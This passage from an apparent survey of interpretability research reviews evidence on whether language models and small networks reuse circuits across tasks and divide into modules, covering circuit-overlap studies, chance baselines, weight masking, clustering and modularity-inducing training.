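The evidence for reuse across tasks is mixed. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when they gave the model letter-string analogies (if "i j k" becomes "i j l", what does "b c d" become?) and verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. Heads that scored highly on the ABA and ABB patterns also tended to score highly on the letter strings. Correlations between the verbal analogies and the other tasks, and between synonyms and antonyms, were lower and sometimes negative. The model therefore seems to use the same general method for all three kinds of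 task, but not always the same heads.

### Symbolic heads by model family and size

Yang and colleagues repeated the pattern task in 13 models from four families, this time with ten examples per prompt.

| Family | Sizes in billions of parameters | Accuracy | Symbol abstraction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.124, 0.335, 0.774, 1.5 | Poor | Very few for ABA, none for ABB |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9, 27 | Nearly perfect | Present |
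| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32, 72 | Nearly perfect | Present |
| Llama-3.1 | 8, 70 | Nearly perfect | Present |

They suggest that these mechanisms may emerge only above a certain model or training dataset size. If the threshold depended only on parameter count, it would lie between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters. But all the smaller models are GPT-2 models and all the larger ones belong to families about five years newer, so differences in training could explain the result just as well. A twelvefold increase in parameters within GPT-2 did not produce reliable symbol abstraction heads, while even the smallest model in each newer family had them.

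Some evidence also suggests that the task doesn't require a large network. Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small transformers on sequences generated from abstract templates. Even a two-layer model learned a template and could use it to continue a sequence correctly. This model may use a different mechanism from the three stages in Llama-3.1, and it did not have to learn anything else. But if two layers are enough when all the training data follow such patterns, GPT-2's failure probably has more to do with what its training rewarded than with a lack of parameters.

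## Comparing circuits across tasks

Function vector heads seem to serve many tasks, but a score for one type of head gives little information about the rest of the model. A more direct test of reuse is to find the circuits for two tasks separately and check whether they share parts. Interpreting an overlap is harder, because the two circuits may also share parts that every task needs.

### Indirect objects and coloured objects

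*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares indirect object identification (IOI) with a task called Colored Objects. The Colored Objects prompt gives a worked example, then describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the colour of one of them. The two tasks share little vocabulary or grammar, but both require the model to pick one item from the prompt and copy it.

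They chose GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads, because GPT-2 Small did poorly on the colours task. They used path patching to find the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on back through the model.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects | Same heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | The giver's name occurs twice | The object in the question occurs twice | Mostly |
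| Direct the mover heads | S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads steer them towards the right colour | No |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the other name | Mover heads copy a colour | Mostly |
| Lower a wrong answer | A negative mover head lowers the giver's logit | The same head is almost inactive | No |

The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads (78%). Only the IOI circuit includes the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the colour circuit includes the three content gatherer heads.

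Merullo and colleagues checked the heads' roles with separate experiments. In one, they stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, and accuracy on the colours fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing randomly among three colours would give. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

Some pairs of tasks overlap less. The circuit for the greater-than task has 18 components, of which four are also in the colour circuit and three in the IOI circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities has 16 components and shares four with each of those two circuits, all of them mover heads. These overlaps of 17–25% are percentages of one circuit's components. The 78% is a percentage of the components in both circuits combined, and these overlaps would be lower if calculated that way.

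But Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects partly because it seemed to need a strategy similar to the one for IOI, so the 78% overlap is probably well above the average for two arbitrary tasks.

### Repairing the colour circuit

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only about half the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one, so they didn't help the model choose. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the S-inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

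The experimenters needed to know the wrong answers to do this, so 93.7% does not measure what the model can do by itself. The negative mover head also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it at wrong answers was almost certain to help.

The effect on the mover heads, which the experimenters did not alter directly, is more informative. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. S-inhibition heads affect mover heads the same way in IOI, so the connection between them works for colours as well as names. This is good evidence of a reusable subroutine, although GPT-2 Medium doesn't use it properly on the colour task without intervention.

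### Digits, number words and months

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied three much more similar tasks. GPT-2 Small had to continue a series of digits, number words or months in short sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." The corrupted prompts replaced the series with random items of the same type, so a head that only recognises months would not count as part of the circuit.

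Several heads mattered in all three tasks. The table gives the loss of performance, measured by logit difference, when the experimenters removed a head from the circuit. (Head 4.4 is head 4 in layer 4, counting from zero.)

| Head | Apparent role | Digits | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Links items of the same type | 28% | 19% | Not reported |
| 4.4 | Links items only if they are in order | 33% | 34% | 73% |
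| 7.11 | Moves information about the series to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes the next | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The MLP in layer 9 mattered even more, since removing it reduced performance by over 90% in each task. On most prompts, the right answer became the model's top prediction only after this layer. Lan and colleagues conclude that the heads find the latest item and the MLP does most of the computation that produces the next one.

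They found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, including one that detects ordered series and one that promotes the next item. This shows that the mechanism is not unique to GPT-2, but it does not isolate an effect of size because the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

Removing the heads in each circuit from Llama-2-7B made the model fail 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when random sets of heads were removed. Counting and arithmetic may therefore share components. But the full circuits have 80 to 100 components, and the random sets excluded any component common to all three circuits. If some of those common components are necessary for every task, removing them would make the model fail at arithmetic even if arithmetic shared no specialized components with counting. Testing the model on an unrelated task, such as naming capitals, after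 removing the same heads would help settle this.

### String operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols. They looked for circuits made of individual neurons, here meaning single entries in the output of an attention or feed-forward layer. Each neuron's activation $z_i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with

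$$m_i z_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar z_i$$

in its place, where $\bar z_i$ is the neuron's average. With the model's own weights fixed, a training procedure adjusts the $m_i$ to minimise

$$L + \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

The loss $L$ measures how well the reduced model reproduces the full model's output, and the second term penalises large circuits. The procedure gradually pushes each $m_i$ to 0 or 1, and the neurons whose $m_i$ ends at 1 form the circuit. When tested on small transformers built from known programs, the method recovered exactly the right neurons.

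Mondorf and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other operations. The circuit for "repeat", which turns A B into A B A B, got 90% of plain copying tasks right. The copy circuit couldn't repeat a string, although repeating amounts to copying twice. It was the smallest of the ten circuits and was mostly contained in the others. One would expect this if the other operations use copying as a subroutine, but the researchers leave that question open.

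Two of their results show that overlap can mislead. On the swap task, the copy circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.64 over all tokens, but only 0.01 on the tokens where copying and swapping give different results. Most of its apparent success came from symbols that stay in place under both operations. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more neurons with each other than most pairs of circuits did, but they did worse than other circuits on each other's tasks.

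Researchers tested whether circuits can be combined by running the model with all the neurons of two circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could do "echo" alone, which turns A B into A B B, but together they got 78% right. The swap and reverse circuits together got 33% on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. But adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit lowered accuracy on the reverse task from 96% to 45%.

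This is weaker evidence of composition than it may seem. Repeating A B and then reversing the result gives B A B A, not A B B, so the combined circuit is not carrying out one operation after the other. The full model can already do echo, and the combined circuit includes more of that model than either circuit alone. A useful control would be to add the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit and measure how much that helps.

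### Overlap expected by chance

Even randomly chosen circuits overlap somewhat. If one has $a$ components and the other $b$, out of $N$ in the model, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{ab}{N}.$$

In Merullo and colleagues' comparison, the IOI circuit has 29 heads and the colour circuit has 28. If both sets were drawn at random from the model's 384 heads, they would share about $29 \times 28 / 384 \approx 2.1$ heads on average, or about 4% of the two circuits combined. They actually share 25, which is too many to be explained by chance.

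Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two circuits each contain 30% of a model's neurons, chosen at random, they share 9% of all neurons on average and together cover 51%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an overlap of about 0.18. Most pairs in Mondorf and colleagues' study overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The largest circuit kept 39% of the neurons, so some pairs may overlap only modestly more than expected by chance.

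The calculation also has to take the type of component into account. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, has 26 MLP layers and 208 attention heads. In circuits that Li and Subramani extracted from it, a typical one has 24 components, about 22 of them MLP layers. Ignoring type, two such circuits should share about 2.5 components. But if each contains 22 of the 26 MLP layers and two of the 208 heads, the expected number is

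$$\frac{22\times 22}{26} + \frac{2 \times 2}{208} \approx 18.6,$$

which is an overlap of about 0.63. The observed overlaps between tasks in the two Gemma models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, so the lowest of them are no higher than chance would produce.

Llama-3.2-3B has relatively more heads, and its circuits contain about 38 heads and 20 MLP layers. Two random circuits of this size would share about 16 components, but the model's circuits shared about 30 on average. This overlap is greater than chance would produce, but it could still consist of components that every task needs.

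### Parts that every task needs

Li and Subramani tested that possibility on six tasks, including two-digit addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their circuit for a task consists of the components that rank in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They removed each circuit from the model and measured the damage to all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they remove the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

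$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 70 points, and removing another task's circuit lowers it by an average of 69. The gap is one point, so the "addition circuit" is hardly specific to addition. The average gap was 0.7 points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with relevance patching.

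Most of these circuits still passed the usual test against matched random sets. This test can show that a part matters, but not whether it matters for one task, a few related tasks or all tasks.

MLP layers account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers, half of the model's total. The other three were attention heads. One attended mostly to the start of the text, which usually means a head contributes little. Another attended to whatever mattered in the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. It may be a reusable component, but Li and Subramani looked only at its attention on 16 prompts per task.

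Like a transformer's first layer, these shared layers meet the definition of a reusable component except that nobody has described their job. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that the shared parts could be real reusable machinery instead of a failure of the method. The same overlap supports either reading, so telling them apart takes further tests:

| Test | Subroutine shared by related tasks | Layer that every task needs |
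|---|---|---|
| Compare with removing a matched random set | More harm | More harm |
| Measure the harm to unrelated tasks | Little | A lot |
| Divide the part into neurons | Related tasks use the same neurons | Tasks may use different neurons in the same layer |

### Finer components and selective removal

When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead of whole layers, the specificity gap rose to 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with relevance patching. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. So the tasks seem to use the same MLP layers but mostly different neurons within them. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features, which are directions that a separate network learns to extract, were about as specific as circuits made of neurons.

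Neuron-level circuits leave out most of what the model uses on any one prompt. On a typical prompt, only about 4% of the most important neurons belonged to the task's overall circuit, compared with 78–89% of the most important components when the units were attention heads and whole layers. Neuron-level circuits also contain no attention heads, so their specificity to a task doesn't show that different tasks use different heads.

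The circuits also differ greatly in size. Removing 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP layers disables about 85% of its MLP neurons, whereas an average neuron-level circuit contains about 1% of them. If the larger removal brings performance on every task close to zero, the specificity gap will be near zero even if the circuits contain task-specific parts. The random control has a related problem in this model, because a circuit with 22 MLP layers leaves only four outside it, too few for a matched set.

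Removing only part of a circuit partly avoids this problem. Li and Subramani limited each circuit to components that ranked in the top 10% on every prompt. For each pair of tasks, they then separately removed the components that the two circuits shared and those that only one contained. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the components found in only one circuit generally harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was again the exception: it lost 95% of its accuracy when they removed the components exclusive to its circuit, while the other tasks lost 25%. Whole heads and layers can therefore be fairly specific to a task, but they rarely were in these experiments.

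The objection applies more to some of the earlier studies than to others. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads in their two main circuits, so shared MLP layers can't explain the 78% overlap. The low overlaps they found with the greater-than and capitals tasks are also some evidence that most of the shared heads are not needed for every task. The mover heads are the most general of them, but they have a specific function, copying, and their behaviour on colours changed as expected from their role in IOI. The objection is stronger against Lan and colleagues' arithmetic results, because they removed many heads at once and compared the harm only with that from removing random sets.

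A shared answer format can also produce overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic problems also affected answers when the problems were written in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the shared heads might help produce that answer instead of weighing the evidence for it. Three of Li and Subramani's six tasks were multiple-choice, and the circuits that relevance patching found for those three overlapped especially strongly.

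### Overlap at different model sizes

Testing whether larger models reuse more components would require comparing circuits for the same tasks across several sizes of one model family. None of these studies did this for complete circuits. Merullo and colleagues came closest with a preliminary analysis that ranked heads in two larger GPT-2 models by their direct effect on the output. Five of the top ten heads for IOI were also in the top ten for Colored Objects in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL.

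Chance would produce an average of 0.14 shared heads in GPT-2 Large and 0.08 in GPT-2 XL, so the overlap in GPT-2 Large is clearly not due to chance. The drop to zero in GPT-2 XL is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models reused more components. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head, even though they were not among the most important heads for the colours task. If a larger model has many mover heads, two tasks could rely on different ones, or rank the same ones differently. The lists of important heads would then overlap less even though both tasks used the same subroutine.

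These figures can't be compared directly with the 78% in GPT-2 Medium because that figure covers several steps of the circuit, not just the last. The two tasks were also the pair that Merullo and colleagues had picked for their similarity, and there was only one model of each size. A fuller comparison would have to correct for circuit size, since circuits tend to grow with the model, and test whether removing the parts important for one task harms performance on the other.

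Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another way model size could matter. In GPT-2 Medium, the content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the content gatherer heads may supply information about which object the question concerns too late for the S-inhibition heads to use it. A deeper model might have more S-inhibition heads in later layers. Size would then affect whether a model can connect its existing components for a new task, as well as whether those components form.

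There is slightly more evidence about training data, but it comes from comparing prompts within a task, not from comparing tasks. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter model, through about 4 trillion tokens of training. Within the first 32 billion tokens, 44–67% of the components important on a given prompt were important on nearly all prompts for that task. Later in the main training run, the figure was 26% or less on every task. However, the model still scored close to chance on most of the tasks, so many of these circuits were for tasks it couldn't yet do.

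## Splitting a network into subnetworks

Researchers who compare circuits start with particular tasks and look for the parts of the network that each task uses. Others start with the weights and ask whether the network divides into modules at all. Removing a module should do little harm to other tasks, so researchers need to test both how well a candidate module works alone and how well the rest of the network works without it.

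### Learning a mask over the weights

A weight mask assigns a one or a zero to every weight in a trained network. Multiplying the weights by the mask deletes some of them and leaves the others unchanged, and the surviving weights form a subnetwork. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, describe how to learn a mask for a chosen function. They mask single weights instead of neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights. The procedure has five steps:

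1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. This probability starts at 0.9.
3. Draw random masks from these probabilities and run the masked network on examples of one subtask only, such as additions.
4. Adjust the $l_i$ to lower
$$L_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$
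5. Repeat the last two steps many times, then keep every weight whose probability is above one half.

The second term favours small subnetworks, as in Mondorf and colleagues' masks over neurons. If $\alpha$ is too low, unnecessary weights stay in the mask, and two functions can seem to share more weights than they do. The mask contains only ones and zeros because rescaling the weights could change what the network computes.

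### A task built from two subroutines

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used masks to test for what they call structural compositionality. A network has this property if it breaks a task into subroutines and carries them out in separate subnetworks.

In one of their tasks, the network receives four images, each with two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule, and the network must pick it out. The network could use one subroutine to detect "inside" and another to detect "contact", or it could learn a single template for the combination.

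After training the network on the full rule, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask on a version of the task where only "inside" mattered. They then tested the subnetwork on two sets of examples, one where the odd image broke only the "inside" condition and one where it broke only the "contact" condition. Finally, they deleted the subnetwork and tested the remaining weights on the same two sets.

Suppose the subnetwork gets 95% of the "inside" examples right and 30% of the "contact" examples, where guessing would give 25%. The gap, "inside" accuracy minus "contact" accuracy, is +65 points. If the remaining weights score 30% and 90%, their gap is −60 points, so deleting the subnetwork removed one subroutine and left the other intact. If the network had learned only a template for the combination, both gaps should be near zero.

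The experimenters used two convolutional networks for images, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and one language model, BERT-Small, which has four transformer layers. They trained three copies of each network and learned three masks per subroutine in each copy. They also tried a vision transformer but left it out because it did not reach 90% accuracy on any task.

In the language tasks, the network has to pick the odd one out of four sentences. In the agreement task, one subroutine determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other does the same for the verb. The pronoun task uses sentences such as "the pilot that the guards admire hurt herself", where the pronoun has to match the noun it refers to.

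The subnetworks always did significantly better on their own subroutine. The results after deletion were mixed. The table shows where the remaining weights had a gap significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

| Network | Task | Gap after deleting each subroutine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Neither |
| ResNet50 | Inside and number of shapes | Both |
| ResNet50 | Contact and number of shapes | Contact only |
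| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Contact only |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and number of shapes | Neither |
| Wide ResNet50 | Contact and number of shapes | Contact only |
| BERT-Small | Subject-verb agreement | Subject only |
| BERT-Small | Pronouns | Both |

Half of the 16 subroutines passed the second test. Many networks therefore seem to contain some modular parts, but few divide a task cleanly in two. A subroutine that fails the test may be spread over many weights that also do other things, or the mask may have missed some of its weights.

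### What a mask can prove

Learning a mask is a form of training, so it might create a function instead of finding one that the network already has. Earlier experiments, which both papers cite, found masks that extract fairly capable subnetworks even from networks with random weights. A subnetwork that works well alone is therefore only weak evidence that the intact network uses it.

Lepori and colleagues checked this by learning masks on untrained networks. The masks again produced subnetworks that did better on the target subroutine, but deleting those subnetworks did not selectively remove the subroutine. The untrained ResNet50 fell to chance on both sets of examples, and the untrained BERT-Small often kept the target subroutine and lost the other one. Among the trained networks, only the three ResNet50 subroutines with no significant gap after deletion were indistinguishable from this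 control. Most of the evidence for modules therefore comes from the deletion test.

The comparison with untrained networks slightly favors the trained ones. For each trained network and subroutine, the experimenters tried up to 24 settings of the masking procedure and chose the one that gave the largest gap after deletion on validation data. They reused those settings for the untrained networks without a separate search. The results therefore describe the most modular division the search could find, and a fairer control would run the same search on the untrained networks.

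To test whether masking changes the operation a network performs, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early layers or only the late ones. If the mask had created a new function, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a feed-forward network with four layers of 2,000 units, which lost much of its accuracy when its early layers were masked. A version with 800 units per layer behaved like the other networks. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the larger network combined several routes to the same answer, and that the mask cut some of those routes partway through. If so, masks may be less reliable in networks with a lot of spare capacity, which would complicate comparisons between model sizes.

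A mask may also be only one of several that work. In small image networks, Csordás and colleagues found that two masks learned separately for the same function overlapped by 93% on average. In one ResNet50, Lepori and colleagues' three masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 96% in every layer, but their masks for the number of shapes overlapped by only 13% to 52%. A list of the weights used to count shapes would depend heavily on the mask chosen, even though deleting the weights picked out by any of these masks might have the same effect.

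### Pretraining and size

Lepori and colleagues also compared BERT-Small networks that started from random weights with networks that had first learned from ordinary text. The pretrained networks divided into modules more consistently on all the language tasks, and the results varied less from one mask to the next. The architecture and number of parameters were the same, so this is evidence about training and not about size. (Two of the three pretrained copies failed to learn the singular version of the pronoun task, so the evidence there is thinner.)

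Pretraining had no clear effect on ResNet50. Its pretraining used only images from the three tasks' training sets, whereas the language model's pretraining text was much more varied. That could explain the different results if modules form because a subroutine is useful in many contexts. For instance, tracking whether a noun is singular helps predict many kinds of sentences. But the two comparisons also differ in architecture and training method, so they can't show that variety was the cause.

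The comparison between the two image networks comes closest to testing the effect of size. Wide ResNet50 had about 71 million weights available for masking, and ResNet50 had about 28 million. Two of the six subroutines passed the deletion test in the wider network, and three passed in the narrower one. The wider network therefore did not appear more modular, but three copies of each network are too few to rule out an effect of size.

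### The same function learned twice

A network can have separate modules without reusing any of them. Lepori and colleagues trained each network on one combined rule, so their experiments test separation more than reuse. Csordás and colleagues used different tasks to test separation and reuse.

To test separation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons. The masks for the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When only the weights in one operation's mask were kept, the feed-forward network tended to perform that operation even if the input called for the other.

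To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output neurons for each. The same adder could have computed both sums. In the feed-forward network, they presented one pair at a time, so the two sums never needed the same neurons at once. They also tested an LSTM.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
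| Feed-forward | Mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | All other weights | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All other weights | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice. To check that their method could detect sharing, the experimenters copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so the middle layers received the same signals from both. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers, which makes the original result much more convincing.

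Csordás and colleagues attribute this to the routing that reuse requires. To send both pairs through one adder, a network has to convert them to a common form and then send each sum to the right place. An ordinary network can do this only with the same kind of weights that do the computing, and learning a second adder seems to be easier. They conclude that sharing depends more on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs than on whether they do the same thing.

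Language models may therefore reuse components more easily than these small networks. All their tasks use the same vocabulary for input and output, and a transformer layer applies the same weights to every token. That could help explain why some circuits in language models share most of their attention heads. However, Csordás and colleagues point out that while one layer can compute $a \times b$ and $c \times d$ in parallel with a single multiplier, $a \times b \times c$ needs the result of the first multiplication before the second can start. A standard transformer would need another multiplier in a later layer.

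In another experiment relevant to network size, they trained a feed-forward network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled differently. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so the tasks could in principle share all the later layers. After each task, they froze the weights it used and left the rest free for the next task. Tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while enough free weights remained, and sharing rose only when these ran out. When they made the masks more likely to include weights already in use, the tasks did share many of the weights in the later layers.

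This suggests that spare capacity can reduce reuse, in which case a larger network would keep more separate copies. But the network learned these tasks one at a time, and its frozen weights could not change for a new task. A language model learns its tasks together, so the same weights can adapt to several at once.

Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then learned masks on restricted sets. In one set, "jump" appeared only alone, while other verbs appeared in combinations. With the mask learned on this set, accuracy fell sharply on the missing combinations, such as "jump twice". If the networks had used general rules, the mask should have kept everything needed for these combinations. Accuracy also fell sharply on hard mathematics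 problems when they learned the mask on easy ones.

They conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. Lepori and colleagues object that nobody had looked for a subnetwork that does the repeating. The mask might also have kept such a subnetwork and removed only the weights that connect "jump" to it, since the restricted examples never used that connection. In the LSTM, the mask did remove almost half of the output-layer weights for "JUMP". The result shows that the connections are specific to combinations, but is weaker evidence that the operations are too.

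### Clusters of connected neurons

A mask can find only a function that the researcher has chosen in advance. An older approach looks at the connections alone. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021), each neuron is a point in a graph, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of the link between two neurons. An algorithm called spectral clustering then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. To measure how good a division is, Filan and colleagues use the normalised cut:

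$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths of all its neurons. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. If two groups each have a volume of 20 and the links between them have a total strength of 2, the n-cut is $2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2$.

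A few very strong weights can make a network look clustered by accident, so Filan and colleagues compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. They divided each network into 12 groups. Six large image networks by other developers were reliably more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Mid-sized networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs mostly were not more clustered than their shuffled copies. The exceptions had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruned, which removes the weakest weights. The large networks also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

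Clustering also depended on the task. Filan and colleagues put two handwritten digits side by side and trained some networks to add them. Other networks saw two examples of the same digit and had only to name it. Relative to shuffled copies of the networks, those trained to add were more clustered than those trained to name, as one would expect if they processed the two halves separately. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on this approach, used random labels and found that clusters formed only when the network managed to learn or memorise something.

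Beating a shuffled copy is a low bar. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), the measure is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

Randomly dividing a network into two clusters of equal size keeps about half of the squared weight within the clusters. Golechha and colleagues' best clustering of a network trained on CIFAR-10 kept about 60%, and the results for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model were similar. About 40% of the squared weight therefore still connected the two clusters, far too much to study either one separately. This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' results, since a network can be more clustered than chance and still have strong connections between its clusters. The clustering algorithm may also have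 missed a better division.

Neither measure shows what a cluster does. Two groups of neurons could have few links between them and still do the same job, as the two adders did.

### Training networks to form modules

Golechha and colleagues next rewarded $C$ during training by subtracting a multiple of it from the loss. They divided the neurons into equal blocks in advance. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly with no connections between blocks anywhere in the model. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with four clusters in its MLP layers. Most predictions then needed only one or two clusters, whereas many needed three or four in a model fine-tuned without the reward.

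These results show that a network can work with separate modules, but they don't explain why one would develop them without being trained to. The approach may also scale poorly. In July 2025, the first author withdrew an earlier paper on it, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), saying that some of its interpretations were wrong and that the techniques had not scaled well. The 2025 paper contains the corrected results.

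Other methods don't assign neurons to modules in advance. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, place neurons in a geometric space and penalise long connections, by analogy with the brain, where wiring takes resources. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, add noise to the neurons. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of one input. The ideal solution has four separate channels, but many other solutions mix the inputs in early layers and separate them again later.

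The noise in each neuron had a variance proportional to $|h|^{\alpha}$, where $h$ is the neuron's activation. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise was equally strong whatever the activation, and no modules formed. With $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$, active neurons were noisier, and the network divided into four channels. For a network with one hidden layer, Qian and colleagues calculate the extra loss that the noise causes:

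$$\Delta L = \sigma_n^2 \sum_{j,k} W_{jk}^2\, |h_k|^{\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the noise and $W_{jk}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $k$ to output $j$. With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, and mixing the inputs costs nothing extra. With $\alpha = 2$, a neuron with an activation of 2 adds four times as much loss as one with an activation of 1, and a silent neuron adds none. Training therefore favours neurons that respond to few inputs and stay quiet otherwise. Using the formula as a penalty, without any noise, also produced modules.

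With this method, stronger noise produced clearer modules but a higher test loss. The number of training examples needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. So even if modules in theory reduce the amount of data a network needs, they can do so only after they have formed. At least for this type of training, more data makes modules more likely.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, got a similar effect by training a network to use fewer weights. The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and was trained to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same two inputs. The loss included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many weights to zero.

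To find the subnetwork for each rule, they removed the weights one at a time and selected the quarter in each layer whose removal most affected that rule. With only these weights, the network still did well on the chosen rule but worse on the others. They also computed a modularity score, which is higher when the selected weights' influence is concentrated on single rules. Without the L1 penalty, the median score over 30 runs was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers. With a penalty of strength 5, it reached 0.88 in the last layer, while the first layer remained mostly shared between rules. A penalty on squared weights had a much weaker effect. A small two-layer transformer also developed subnetworks for particular rules under the L1 penalty.

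Each rule had its own output neurons, which may partly explain why the last layer became so specialised. Shi and colleagues could also connect the extracted subnetworks along new paths and rebuild a combined computation without retraining. This shows that the parts can be reused when experimenters join them, but it doesn't show whether the intact network uses its $a+b$ subnetwork to compute $a(a+b)$.

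In both experiments, changing the training objective created modules in a network of fixed size. Weight decay, the usual penalty in language-model training, produced no modules in Qian and colleagues' network and only weak specialisation in Shi and colleagues'. That may be one reason Golechha and colleagues found such entangled clusters in Pythia.

### Parameter decomposition

Masks and clusters assign whole weights or neurons to modules. But one weight can contribute to several functions, and one function can be spread over several attention heads. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, apply it to a whole language model for the first time. They write each weight matrix as

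$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Each term, called a subcomponent, measures how much of the direction $V_c$ the input contains and writes that amount in the direction $U_c$. If the input contains none of $V_c$, the subcomponent does nothing. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and an extra term makes up any difference between their sum and the original weights.

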